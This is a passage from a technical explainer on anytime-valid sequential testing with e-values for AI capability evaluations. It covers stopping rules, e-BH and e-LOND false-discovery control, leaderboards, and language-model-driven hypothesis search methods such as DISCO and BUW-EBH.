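| First toss | Second toss | Tosses used | Final e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected e-value is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 even though the coin is fair. This happens because the evaluator has used one stream to learn later results in the other, although neither stream is faulty by itself.

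Each test still controls its own error rate. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the e-process ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 5%, so the bound holds however the evaluator chooses when to stop. The reciprocal of the stopped e-value is therefore a valid p-value. But e-BH requires the stopped e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null. Without that, its FDR guarantee is only as strong as that of BH on p-values with unknown dependence. For 40 tests and an FDR limit of 10%, the worst-case FDR is then 43%.

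If the streams are independent, the problem can't arise. For dependent streams, Wang and colleagues show that all-data rules are safe if the results of each round, once its inputs have been chosen, don't depend on anything in earlier rounds. The evaluator can still use earlier results to choose the inputs, and results within a round can depend on one another in any way.

#### Prompts in step and out of step

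Suppose the 40 tests in a suite all concern population claims and use the same prompts. The evaluator draws a new prompt at random, runs every test on it, updates the 40 e-values, and only then decides whether to continue. Because each prompt is a fresh draw, the evaluator can't predict from earlier results whether the next one will be easy. The condition therefore holds, and the evaluator can use any stopping rule, including one that depends on the current list of flags. The same is true if the evaluator runs all the tests together on batches of ten prompts.

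The evaluator can also stop one test early and freeze its e-value at its current level. If they later resume that test, they should use new prompts. Returning to the skipped ones would mean the tests no longer go through the prompts together.

To see what goes wrong in that case, suppose the earlier model solves only the 10% of tasks that resemble published examples on each of two different tests, so both nulls are true. The evaluator runs both tests on 25 random prompts, then runs only the first test on another 25. If the first test has at least five successes in this second batch, the evaluator runs the second test on those 25 prompts too. Otherwise, the second test stops at 25 prompts.

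The first test has fewer than five successes in the second batch about 90% of the time, and the second test's e-value then stays the same. In the other 10% of evaluations, the extra batch always multiplies the second test's e-value by at least 1.6, and sometimes by far more. The final e-value averages about 1.8. If every absent capability had an average that high, e-BH's limit would rise from 10% to as much as 18%. The error would be smaller if prompts that are easy on one test were less often easy on the other.

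Madras and colleagues use a similar condition in their search for behavior patterns, and note that a static model satisfies it naturally, because its response to a given prompt does not depend on earlier responses. This is true once the prompt is known, but a population claim is about an average over prompts, so the prompts must also be new to the evaluator. Reading the next prompt before deciding whether to continue can cause the same error, because an expert may be able to tell that the prompt is easy. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows the evaluator to see the next input before deciding, but only when the null limits the expected result for every possible input, as in "at most 0.10 on every prompt" rather than "at most 0.10 on average".

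Reading finished transcripts doesn't invalidate the bets described here, as long as the remaining prompts are fresh draws. Some e-processes are more fragile because they use only a summary of the data. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) tested whether a series of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process that is valid only for stopping rules based on certain summary statistics. They stopped at the first run of five zeros in the raw data. Across 10,000 simulated random series, the e-process averaged 1.39 at that point.

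If the tests can't be synchronized, for example because different teams run them, the easiest solution is to decide when to stop each test using only its own data. Each team might stop when its e-value reaches 400 or after 100 prompts. Each stopped e-value is then valid on its own, and e-BH works under any dependence between them. But the teams can't stop the whole suite once it has produced enough flags.

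### Stopping partway through a fixed list

A claim about one particular list of prompts can't be tested on fresh random prompts. In the earlier example, a model that solves only the first five of 50 prompts has an e-value of 243 after those five, although its average on the list is exactly 0.10. Moving the tests through the list in step does not help, because every test reaches the easy prompts first.

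Putting the list in random order allows a different kind of bet. Suppose the null is that a complete run of the 50 prompts, with one response each, would contain at most five successes. If the first ten prompts include three successes, the null allows at most two among the remaining 40. The evaluator can therefore bet against a success rate of 2/40 = 0.05 on the next prompt instead of 0.10. In general, after t prompts with s successes, the break-even rate is

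(5 − s) / (50 − t).

A sixth success disproves the null outright. Khosravi and Huo make this correction when comparing two models. In the same setting, *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) builds intervals for a list's average that remain valid after every draw. In one of its examples, drawing 61 balls from an urn is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the urn holds more green balls than red ones.

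This method treats the score on each prompt as fixed, so its result applies only to a single run. A model with a 0.10 chance of success on every prompt has six or more successes in 38% of complete runs, so exceeding five is poor evidence that its average success rate is above 0.10. To test the average success rate, the evaluator can draw each prompt at random from the whole list, as described earlier. Hsu and Shekhar explain why cleverer rules for choosing prompts can backfire. A response to a rarely chosen prompt has to count for more, so the evaluator has to bet less on every response to keep the e-value from going negative. The evaluator can also run the whole list several times and stop only between complete runs.

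### Repairing an e-process with an adjuster

An adjuster makes an e-process valid for every stopping rule, whatever information the rule uses. The evaluator takes M, the highest value the e-process has reached so far, and replaces the e-value with A(M), where A is an increasing function that satisfies

∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity.

The peak must be reduced because its average under the null can be far too large. An e-process can reach x with probability up to 1/x, and if it reached every x above 1 with exactly that probability, its average peak would be infinite. Dividing by x² inside the integral limits how much evidence the evaluator can claim for a peak of each height. Choe and Ramdas proved that this reduction works for every e-process, and that any function that works for all of them must essentially be an adjuster.

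The table shows the level the e-process must reach under each of three adjusters. The evaluator must choose the adjuster in advance. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for a lone flag if the e-process grows at the likelihood-ratio bet's average rate and the true success rate is 0.3.

| Adjuster | Peak needed for an e-value of 50 | Peak needed for an e-value of 400 | Prompts for a lone flag |
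|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 400 | 39 |
| 0.1 × M^0.9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60 |
| (M − 1 − ln M) / (ln M)² | 3,300 | 46,000 | 70 |
| √M − 1 | 2,600 | 161,000 | 78 |

Even the best adjuster raises the number of prompts by about half. When prompts are expensive, synchronizing the tests costs much less and gives the same guarantee. Adjusters make more sense for evidence already collected by several teams, when nobody can reconstruct what each team knew when it stopped testing.

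### Flags that disappear

Stopped e-BH gives a guarantee for the list of flags at the moment the evaluator stops. The list can shrink as well as grow while testing continues. With two capabilities and an FDR limit of 10%, e-BH flags one capability if its e-value is at least 20, or both if each e-value is at least 10. If the e-values are 15 and 8 at the first look and 8 and 15 at the second, e-BH flags nothing at either look. If the evaluator had paused the first test at 15 and continued only the second, e-BH would have flagged both capabilities.

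Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that evaluators should never have to regret collecting more data. The obvious way to achieve this, running e-BH on the highest value each e-process has reached, can fail to control the false discovery rate across several tests, as they show with a counterexample. Using the highest value is valid for a single test because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the e-process ever crosses the rejection threshold when the null hypothesis is true.

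Both null hypotheses in the example are true. With the FDR limit set at 10%, both e-processes start at 5 in a fifth of runs and at 0 in the rest, so each starts at 1 on average. At every step, one of three equally likely things happens: both halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the reverse. Each e-process is valid because its average factor per step is (0.5 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 1. But the two usually peak at different times, so e-BH combines peaks that never occurred together. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 10.8%. Closed e-BH has the same problem, and so does averaging the peaks to control the chance of any spurious flag.

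An excess of 8% of the limit is small, but it comes from one example and is not an upper bound. The reciprocal of a peak is a valid p-value, so running e-BH on peaks is the same as running BH on those p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate within its limit if the tests are independent or satisfy PRDS. Otherwise, the proven bound for 40 tests is again 43%. In Tavyrikov and colleagues' simulation of 200 correlated tests, e-BH on the peaks stayed well within its limit. Adjusting the peaks first guaranteed control but found noticeably fewer real effects.

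For most suites, it is better to use current e-values and accept that a flag may disappear. The evaluator should then report only the final list. A developer needs the stronger guarantee if they publish a list every week and treat every capability that ever appeared on one as a finding.

### Testing one model version after another

If a developer runs a 40-capability suite on every new model version, the number of tests keeps growing. The cutoffs in e-BH depend on the final number of tests, which nobody knows in advance. Online procedures solve this by deciding each test when it finishes and never revising the decision.

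Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced one called e-LOND. Before starting, the evaluator divides the error budget by choosing a share γₜ for each future test t, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. If R is the number of flags so far, e-LOND flags test t when its e-value is at least

1 / (α × γₜ × (R + 1)).

Each flag makes later flags easier, because one more error is a smaller share of a longer list. The proof resembles the one for e-BH. A spurious flag at test t adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false discovery proportion, now or later, since the list never shrinks. The cutoff ensures that 1/(R + 1) is at most α × γₜ × eₜ, where eₜ is the e-value. The expected values of those terms add up to at most α. As with e-BH, the tests can depend on one another in any way. The equivalent procedure for p-values has stricter cutoffs unless the tests are independent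 or positively dependent.

#### Spending the error budget

A common choice of shares is 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These shares shrink quickly over a capability suite. With a limit of 10% and no earlier flags, the first test needs an e-value of 20, and the 41st, which is the first test of the second model version, needs 17,220.

Dividing the budget by version works better. Version v receives a share of 1/(v(v + 1)), divided equally among its 40 tests, so the cutoff is 400 × v(v + 1)/(R + 1). Assuming no earlier flags, the table shows the cutoff for the first flag on each version and the number of prompts needed to reach it at average growth if the true success rate is 0.3.

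| Version | e-value needed, no earlier flags | e-value needed, eight flags on each earlier version | Prompts, no earlier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 44 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 267 | 51 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 364 | 61 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 603 | 70 |

Evidence grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the tenth version needs only about 60% more prompts than the first, although its cutoff is 55 times as high. An evaluator who expects exactly five versions can instead give each one a fifth of the budget, which makes the cutoff 2,000/(R + 1) for all five.

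The third column has the same drawback as pooling different domains in one family. Suppose the first nine versions produce 72 true flags, mostly for the same eight capabilities, and the tenth version's only flag is false. The overall false discovery proportion is 1/73, or 1.4%, but the proportion for the newest model is 100%. If people will make decisions from each version's report separately, a new FDR limit for each version is more useful, though it gives a weaker guarantee for the whole series.

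A new test may also start before earlier ones have finished. Xu and Ramdas handle this by counting the unfinished tests as unflagged when they set the new test's cutoff. This keeps the guarantee but makes the cutoff somewhat stricter.

#### Moving leftover evidence to later tests

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents two improvements on e-LOND. One extends the closure idea behind closed e-BH to a stream of tests. The other lets later tests use evidence left over from earlier ones. A flagged test can contribute part of the amount by which its e-value exceeds its current requirement, and an unflagged test can contribute its e-value. Each contribution is capped at 1, then weighted in proportion to the test's share of the budget.

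Suppose the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the limit is 10%, and the first test has an e-value of 30, above its cutoff of 20. The second test would normally need an e-value of 30, but the donation reduces this to 27. The effect is much larger after many flags. If the first nine tests all produce flags, the tenth needs an e-value of 11 instead of 110. This is allowed because one error among ten flags is an FDP of exactly 10%. As with the closed procedures for a single suite, the evaluator should report the individual e-values along with the flags.

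Both versions flag everything that e-LOND flags, and sometimes more. They also limit the average of the highest FDP reached at any time, a stronger guarantee than limiting the FDR at each time separately. On records of New York taxi demand, e-LOND made 8 discoveries during known unusual periods, the closed version made 10 and the donation version made 16. Neither version always beats the other. In simulations, the closed version gained more as the share of real effects rose, but this gain may not appear in a suite for dangerous capabilities.

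#### Reusing the prompts

Using the same prompts for every version makes the results dependent. e-LOND allows this, but it makes repeated flags weaker evidence. Suppose the model that solves only tasks resembling published examples has four later versions that behave the same way. An exact test on 50 random tasks wrongly flags each version about 2.5% of the time. If all five versions use the same draw, the test flags either all of them or none. With new prompts for each version, there is a 12% chance that the test flags at least one version, but almost no chance that it flags all five. Five flags in a row on the same prompts are therefore little better evidence for the population claim than one.

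Reusing prompts can also make an individual e-value invalid if the evaluator uses an earlier version's results to set the bets or to decide when to stop the new test. Under e-LOND, stopping when the e-value reaches the current cutoff uses those results, because the cutoff depends on the number of earlier flags, which depends partly on how easy the prompts are. The evaluator can avoid this by using a fixed number of prompts, or a stopping level chosen before testing the first version.

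A more serious leak occurs when the developer trains the new version on the old prompts, or chooses it because it did well on them. Its success on those prompts then no longer shows how it would do on other prompts from the population. No correction for multiple testing can fix that, so the evaluator needs prompts that the developer hasn't used.

### Leaderboards that stay valid while they update

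Two methods from September 2026 apply e-processes to leaderboards, where every model answers the same questions. Both control the FWER, which here means the chance of ever reporting a false difference.

#### Updating after every question

Khosravi and Huo score all the models on one question at a time, in a shared random order. For each ordered pair of models, a bet wins when the first model outscores the second. The bets are dependent, but because all the models are scored on the same question at each step, each pair's e-process is valid even when the decision to stop depends on the data from every pair.

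The method then considers every possible ranking of the models, with ties allowed. If a ranking is correct, the e-values for all differences that contradict it should stay small. The method averages those e-values, which is valid however they depend on one another, and permanently rules out the ranking when the average reaches 20. It reports only the conclusions that hold in every remaining ranking. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, it reported a false difference in 1.6% of runs.

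On real results from 395 models, the share of true differences that the method could establish early varied widely between benchmarks. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it had established half of the true differences by the halfway point on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only 2% on WinoGrande and none on ARC-Challenge, which both test reasoning. By the end, it had established 82% to 99% on each of the six benchmarks. With all 395 models included, it had established 86% on MMLU by the halfway point, because most models' scores are far apart.

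The evaluator can also stop running a model once the question about that model is settled. Finding out which of the 395 models rank in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the responses in a full evaluation. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%, because they are closest to the boundary. In a simulation, stopping each model separately used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all models had to stop together. A stopped model keeps its current e-values. Using their past peaks instead would bring back the problem that Tavyrikov and colleagues found.

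These claims concern the scores in one complete run of the benchmark or, if the questions are a random sample from a population, the average over that population. An evaluator who plans to check the results only once, early in the run, will establish more differences with an ordinary fixed-sample method.

#### Updating after every complete run

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make claims about average success over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. Their method, BB-EDGE, runs every model on the whole benchmark several times and updates the leaderboard only between complete runs. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases.

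A fixed list of questions causes difficulty because two models can be equal on average but have different strengths. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and model A always wins the first while model B always wins the second. If the evaluator bets half the stake on A for both questions, each run multiplies the e-value by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But if the evaluator learns from the first run and bets on A only for the first question, each later run multiplies the e-value by 1.5, so it grows without limit even though the models are equal on average. Gao and colleagues prove that, for the kind of bet they use, the stakes must be proportional to each question's weight in the average. BB-EDGE can still use earlier runs to predict the score on each question, and accurate predictions reduce a penalty for random variation.

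Questions that depend on one another, such as the turns of a single conversation, go into one block, and BB-EDGE bets on the block's average. In simulations, it kept its error rate within 5%. A method designed for a stream of fresh questions exceeded that rate both when models had different strengths and when results within a conversation were related.

BB-EDGE compared ten open-weight models on GSM8K and ordered 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs. The best competing method with the same guarantee needed six runs. On ACEBench, which tests the use of software tools, BB-EDGE identified the top four models after four runs, while the competitor took 17. These results rely on complete runs being independent, which can't be confirmed from the scores alone. Using different random seeds doesn't make runs independent if they share, for example, cached responses or state on the provider's servers.

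#### Adding a new model

Khosravi and Huo's method requires the full set of models at the start, and Gao and colleagues also compare a fixed set of candidates, so neither guarantee covers a model added later. An evaluator could treat the new model's comparisons as new tests in an online procedure such as e-LOND. Comparing it with 20 existing models in both directions would take 40 tests, the same number as one run of the capability suite. This would control the FDR instead of the FWER. If the leaderboard is used to make population claims, the new and existing models should also answer new questions, because the old results already show which of the old questions are easy.

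## Testing capabilities proposed during the evaluation

The procedures so far assume that the evaluator listed the capabilities to test before sampling any responses. Evaluators also read a model's responses and notice that it is surprisingly good at something they hadn't thought of. The evaluator may itself be a language model, which can propose hypotheses much faster than people can check them. This search is useful because nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. But the responses that suggested a hypothesis can't also be used as evidence for it.

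### Why a new hypothesis needs new responses

Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on each of 20 kinds of chemistry task, and an evaluator collects 50 independent responses for each kind. If the evaluator chooses one kind to test before seeing the responses, and flags a capability at ten or more successes, the chance of a false flag is 2.5%. If the evaluator instead picks the kind with the most successes and tests it on the same responses, the chance is about 39%.

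The evaluator could correct for all 20 tests if the list of 20 kinds were fixed. But an evaluator who reads the responses and describes what the successes have in common is choosing from more possible groupings than anyone can count. About 100 of the 1,000 responses are successes. A description that happens to fit ten of those successes and no failures has an apparent p-value of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, even if the grouping is meaningless.

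The solution is to follow the usual order of a scientific test, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes as fixing a hypothesis, collecting independent samples, and then running the test. A claim about a population of prompts also needs new prompts, because the original ones may have suggested the hypothesis by being unusually easy.

### Splitting the budget

Madras and colleagues give a simple procedure for a search run by a language model. The evaluator spends half the budget on the search, which returns a list of hypotheses, and divides the other half equally among them, testing each on new prompts. With a budget of 900 responses and 15 hypotheses, each hypothesis gets 30 new responses. Each test gives a p-value, which the evaluator converts to an e-value before running e-BH.

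The recipe uses a maximum number of proposals, set in advance, as the number of tests in e-BH. The evaluator could instead use the number of hypotheses that enter the testing phase, because the first half of the data determines that number and the e-values from the second half are valid whatever happened in the first. This count excludes ideas discarded before testing but includes every hypothesis that enters the testing phase, even if its first few responses look unpromising.

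For hypotheses about success rates, the likelihood-ratio bet is again more sensitive than converting p-values to e-values. With 15 tests, 30 responses per test, a null success rate of 0.10 and an FDR limit of 10%, flagging only one test requires 10 successes on that test with the bet and 13 with the p-value calibrator e = 0.5/√p.

Splitting the budget is safe but inflexible. A hypothesis still receives its full share after failing its first ten prompts, and an idea that occurs to the evaluator during testing comes too late to receive a share.

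### When the number of tests depends on the results

A more efficient evaluator would alternate between proposing and testing hypotheses, dropping weak ones early to test others instead. The total number of tests, K, then depends on the results, so the e-BH proof no longer holds.

The proof's last step uses only the fact that each absent capability's e-value, eᵢ, has an expected value of at most 1, which is enough if K is constant. If K varies with the results, the proof needs a bound on the expected value of eᵢ/K, which can be too large if eᵢ tends to be high when K is small.

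Suppose a model has none of the capabilities an evaluator might propose, and the FDR limit is 10%. The evaluator tests one hypothesis at a time and stops as soon as e-BH, run on all the tests so far, flags a capability. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 10 to be flagged, so the evaluator chooses a test that gives an e-value of 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. If the result is 0, the second hypothesis needs an e-value of 20, so the evaluator chooses a test that gives 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, and so on. Every e-value is valid, but the FDR is 14.5% if the evaluator tries up to two hypotheses and 35% with up to 40.

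Rerunning e-BH after every test also makes flags unstable, as Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024) point out in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*. Suppose the first three hypotheses have e-values of 15, 0 and 16. The first hypothesis is flagged after one test, when the threshold is 10. It loses its flag after the second test, when the threshold for flagging one hypothesis is 20, and regains it after the third, when two hypotheses can be flagged if each has an e-value of at least 15.

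#### Setting a maximum in advance

The evaluator can restore the guarantee by choosing an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, K̄, before starting. If fewer are tested, e-BH treats the missing ones as having e-values of zero. The e-value cutoff for flagging k hypotheses becomes K̄/(αk). If the limit is 200 and the evaluator tests 40, every cutoff is five times higher than it would be with a list of 40 fixed in advance. At α = 0.1, flagging a single hypothesis then requires an e-value of 2,000 instead of 400.

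With the likelihood-ratio bet and a true success rate of 0.3, reaching an e-value five times as large takes about 49 prompts at average growth instead of 39. If the true rate is 0.2 and the evaluator designs the bet for it, it takes about 171 instead of 135. An evaluator who has only one p-value per hypothesis and converts it with e = 0.5/√p needs a larger increase in evidence, because an e-value five times as large requires a p-value 25 times as small.

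This is stricter than the FDR limit requires. The FDR is at most α × E[K₀]/K̄, where K₀ is the number of tested capabilities that are absent. If the evaluator always tests 40 hypotheses, the FDR is at most 2%, although the evaluator was willing to accept 10%.

If the evaluator chooses a smaller maximum and then tests more hypotheses than it allows, keeping only those with the largest e-values invalidates the guarantee. Keeping a random subset is valid but throws away evidence. Stopping at the maximum may leave part of the budget unused.

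#### Different weights for earlier and later proposals

Fischer and colleagues handle an unlimited number of hypotheses by giving each position in the sequence a weight, γᵢ, before testing starts. The weights add up to at most 1. Their online e-BH procedure flags hypothesis i when its e-value is at least

1 / (k × α × γᵢ),

where k is the largest number for which at least k hypotheses meet this condition. A flag is permanent, but a hypothesis that misses its cutoff can still receive one later, as other flags accumulate.

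Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the limit is 10%. The first two hypotheses have e-values of 12 and 40. The e-LOND procedure from the previous section flags neither, because its cutoffs for them are 20 and 60. Online e-BH flags both after the second test, because the cutoffs fall to 10 and 30 when two hypotheses are flagged together. With the same weights, it always flags at least as many hypotheses as e-LOND. Its guarantee holds under any dependence between the e-values, even if the evaluator uses the flags so far to decide when to stop.

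Even with weights, testing still loses power when the number of tests is unknown. With these weights, the 40th hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 16,400 to be flagged if no others are. Equal weights for 200 positions give the same cutoffs as setting a maximum of 200 tests in advance.

### How DISCO counts only the tests it runs

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to use the observed number of tests in e-BH. It limits how much information about the responses reaches the part of the system that chooses hypotheses. If none did, the number of tests would be independent of the results and ordinary e-BH would be valid. DISCO lets a small amount through and adjusts the guarantee to account for it.

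Before starting, the evaluator chooses an e-value, e_max, at which testing of a hypothesis stops, a maximum number of rounds per hypothesis, n_max, and a division of e-values into a few ranges, or bins. Each round then has the following steps:

1. **Selecting.** A language model, the selector, proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. It sees the text of earlier hypotheses, the number of rounds each has had and the bins their e-values fell into, but none of the responses.
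2. **Fixing the test.** The first time the selector chooses a hypothesis, another agent writes down the statistical test, the null success rate and the direction of the effect. These stay the same in later rounds.
3. **Sampling.** A separate call to a language model writes a batch of prompts from the text of the hypothesis. It sees which prompts DISCO has already used for that hypothesis, but no responses. The target model then answers the new prompts.
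4. **Updating.** A grader scores the responses, and the test gives a p-value. DISCO converts it to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
5. **Freezing.** If the running e-value has reached e_max, or the hypothesis has had n_max rounds, DISCO never samples it again.

When the budget runs out, DISCO runs e-BH on all the hypotheses, using the number it tested.

For example, suppose e_max is 50 and three batches for one hypothesis have p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025. With the calibrator e = 0.5/√p, the batches multiply the e-value by 2.5, 5 and 10, so it rises to 2.5, then 12.5, then 125, and DISCO freezes the hypothesis after the third batch. With three bins, the selector might receive only the label "moderate evidence" after each of the first two batches and "strong evidence" after the third.

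#### The four assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Frozen e-processes | The evaluator sets e_max and n_max in advance, and DISCO never samples a hypothesis again after freezing it |
| E-value binning | The selector learns about responses only through bins that the evaluator chose in advance |
| Known null distribution | When a null is true, its p-values follow a known distribution that doesn't depend on the prompts |
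| Memoryless sampling | Given the prompt, a response doesn't depend on earlier prompts, responses or hypotheses |

Together, these assumptions make an absent capability's exact e-value independent of everything DISCO does with the other hypotheses, given the bin history. If the selector's only information about an e-value is that it is still below e_max, its choices are the same whether the value is 0.1 or 40. Once the bin history is known, the number of tests therefore gives no further information about that e-value.

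#### The guarantee before a run

The first theorem covers a selector that sees two bins, below e_max and at or above it. It states that

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H.

E_A is the average e-value of an absent capability that has stayed below e_max, at the number of rounds where this average is largest. E_A is at most 1, because the average over all outcomes is at most 1 and E_A leaves out the highest e-values. P_H is the probability that an absent capability reaches e_max within n_max rounds. The evaluator can estimate both by simulation.

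The two terms cover two kinds of run. If no absent capability reaches e_max, the usual e-BH argument works with E_A in place of 1. If at least one does, the proof counts every flag as spurious. The probability of such a run is at most K̄ × P_H, where K̄ is again a preset maximum. K̄ still affects the guarantee, but it multiplies a small probability instead of every cutoff.

These examples from the paper use an α of 5%, a budget of 900 responses and at most 30 hypotheses. The parameter κ is the calibrator setting called k earlier, and a smaller κ means a more aggressive bet.

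| κ | e_max | n_max | Bins | P_H | E_A | FDR bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.75 | 12% | 6.8% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.00097 | 0.82 | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.00056 | 5.3 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.00006 | 1.00 | 5.2% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the bound is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 12%. The tighter bound accounts for the budget of 30 rounds, which is enough to test 30 hypotheses once or ten hypotheses three times, but not to give all 30 hypotheses three chances to reach e_max.

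The third row shows how much the bound can worsen when feedback is more detailed. With an extra bin, the selector can tell when an absent capability has a fairly high e-value, and the average e-value in that upper bin is 5.3. The main text's range of 4.6% to 11% for the example bounds excludes this case.

If the bound is above the target, the evaluator can run e-BH at a stricter level, α*, to compensate. For a 5% target, α* is 2.6% in the first row and 0.73% in the third. In the second row it is 5.4%, so e-BH can be slightly more lenient than usual.

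#### The guarantee after a run

The second theorem uses the results of a completed run in which DISCO tested K hypotheses. For each hypothesis that stayed below e_max, the evaluator calculates the expected null e-value given the number of rounds it had. The evaluator then adds up these values and divides by K to get ε.

If no absent capability reached e_max, the FDR given the run's bins and number of tests is at most α × ε. The evaluator can therefore run e-BH at α/ε. The probability that an absent capability did reach e_max is at most the expected value of

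δ = K × P_H.

Suppose DISCO tests 40 hypotheses with the settings in the last row of the table. Ten reach e_max, and the other 30 would each have an expected e-value of 1.00 if the capability were absent. Then ε is 30/40 = 0.75, so for a 10% limit the evaluator can run e-BH at 13.3%. To flag ten hypotheses together, each needs an e-value of at least 30 instead of 40. The chance that the guarantee doesn't apply, δ, is only 0.24% here, but it would be about 10% with the settings in the first row.

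The α × ε limit is therefore not a limit on the overall FDR. In the paper's experiments, δ averaged about 4% on text tasks and 2% on image tasks, so a 10% limit after the run corresponds to overall limits of about 14% and 12%. To keep the overall FDR within α, the evaluator can run e-BH at (α − δ)/ε instead.

Madras and colleagues also describe a version in which the selector sees exact e-values and can read the responses. The extra information can help the search, but the bound then uses the actual e-values of the hypotheses below e_max instead of their expected values, and a few e-values just below e_max can make it useless. If e_max is 50 and four of 40 hypotheses finish at 45, those four alone add 4.5 to ε, and e-BH has to run at about 2% for a 10% limit. Without boosting, at most a tenth of the flags in this version can come from hypotheses that never reached e_max.

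#### Applying DISCO to capability thresholds

The assumption that the null distribution is known is hard to satisfy in a capability suite. The null hypothesis "success rate at most 0.10" includes rates of 0.10 and 0.02, which give different distributions of p-values. Simulations at exactly 0.10 don't necessarily cover the lower rates, because E_A can be higher for a conservative test.

The paper's appendix has a weaker guarantee that requires valid p-values but not a known distribution:

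FDR ≤ α + K̄/e_max.

With 30 possible hypotheses and an e_max of 50, the second term is 60%, so the bound is useless. A higher e_max fixes this. For example, 200 possible hypotheses, an α of 5% and an e_max of 4,000 give a total limit of 5% + 5% = 10%. If the evaluator then tests 40 hypotheses, a hypothesis flagged alone needs an e-value of 40/0.05 = 800, compared with 2,000 under a preset maximum. The drawback is that the selector gets very little feedback, only whether a hypothesis's e-value has reached 4,000.

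#### The simpler version with a preset number

The paper also introduces BUW-EBH (Bandit Uniform-Weighted e-BH). A bandit method uses the results so far to choose which option to sample next. BUW-EBH has no bins, and its selector has access to every response and the exact e-values. It runs e-BH with the preset maximum K̄ and requires only valid p-values and memoryless sampling.

| | DISCO with a few bins | BUW-EBH |
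|---|---|---|
| What the selector sees | Hypotheses, prompts and bins | Everything, including responses |
| Number of tests used in e-BH | Number tested | Preset maximum |
| Null distribution | Known, or a weaker bound applies | Any, if p-values are valid |
| Freezing | Required | Optional |

BUW-EBH is better if reading responses leads to much better hypotheses, or if the evaluator can predict the number of tests fairly well. DISCO is better if that number is hard to predict and the selector can work from brief feedback. In the paper's experiments, DISCO made more discoveries that held up on fresh prompts.

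#### Reusing prompts and responses

Reusing prompts across hypotheses can break the assumption about the null distribution. Suppose two hypotheses are claims about a wider population of tasks, and DISCO tests both on the same 30 prompts, with new responses for each. If the prompts happen to be easy, both e-values rise, so the second hypothesis's bin carries information about the first one's exact e-value. The selector uses that bin to decide how many more hypotheses to try, so the number of tests depends on the first e-value, even given that e-value's own bins. DISCO avoids repeating prompts within a hypothesis, but its prompt writer isn't given the prompts used for other hypotheses, so an evaluator making population claims should exclude those too.

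BUW-EBH tolerates dependence between hypotheses, but its selector uses data on which old prompts the model solved. If the selector proposes a hypothesis that fits those results and tests it on the same prompts, the hypothesis's e-value is invalid even when considered alone.

Reusing responses breaks memoryless sampling, because a copied response depends completely on an earlier one. It also brings back the original problem if the selector has read the response or learned which bin it produced.

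Changing a hypothesis during testing causes a similar problem. Suppose early results suggest that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory protocols in general but can troubleshoot protocols for copying DNA. The narrower claim is a new hypothesis, so its e-value has to start at 1, and it counts as another test. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method could allow data reuse or modified hypotheses without losing its guarantee.

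### Testing whether any failure mode exists

An evaluator may care more about whether a model has any weakness than about identifying each one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any weakness exists. The auditor can read every earlier response, change what to search for after each one and stop at any time.

They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of the population, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The framework has two opposed null hypotheses:

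- **The model's null** states that no failure mode exists, so every sufficiently large group has an average score of at least q.
- **The auditor's null** states that the auditor's strategy finds a failure mode within a budget of m cases and samples only from failing groups after that.

Rejecting the first null means that the system has a failure mode. Rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

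#### Betting against the system

At each step, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will fail. The null hypothesis is that the system's accuracy is at least q in every group the auditor could choose. If q is 0.85 and the auditor expects an accuracy of 0.5 in the chosen group, a failure multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 and a success multiplies it by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59. Under the null hypothesis, the average factor is at most 1 for every group, so the auditor can invent a new group after each response without correcting for multiple tests.

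If the auditor samples from a group with a true accuracy of 0.6 and this bet grows at its average rate, it takes about 18 cases to reach 20, which is enough to reject the null at the 5% level.

Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes. The first uses a fixed expected accuracy, as in this example, and the second estimates it from earlier cases. The other two add protection against a slow start by dividing the initial stake among bets that begin at different times.

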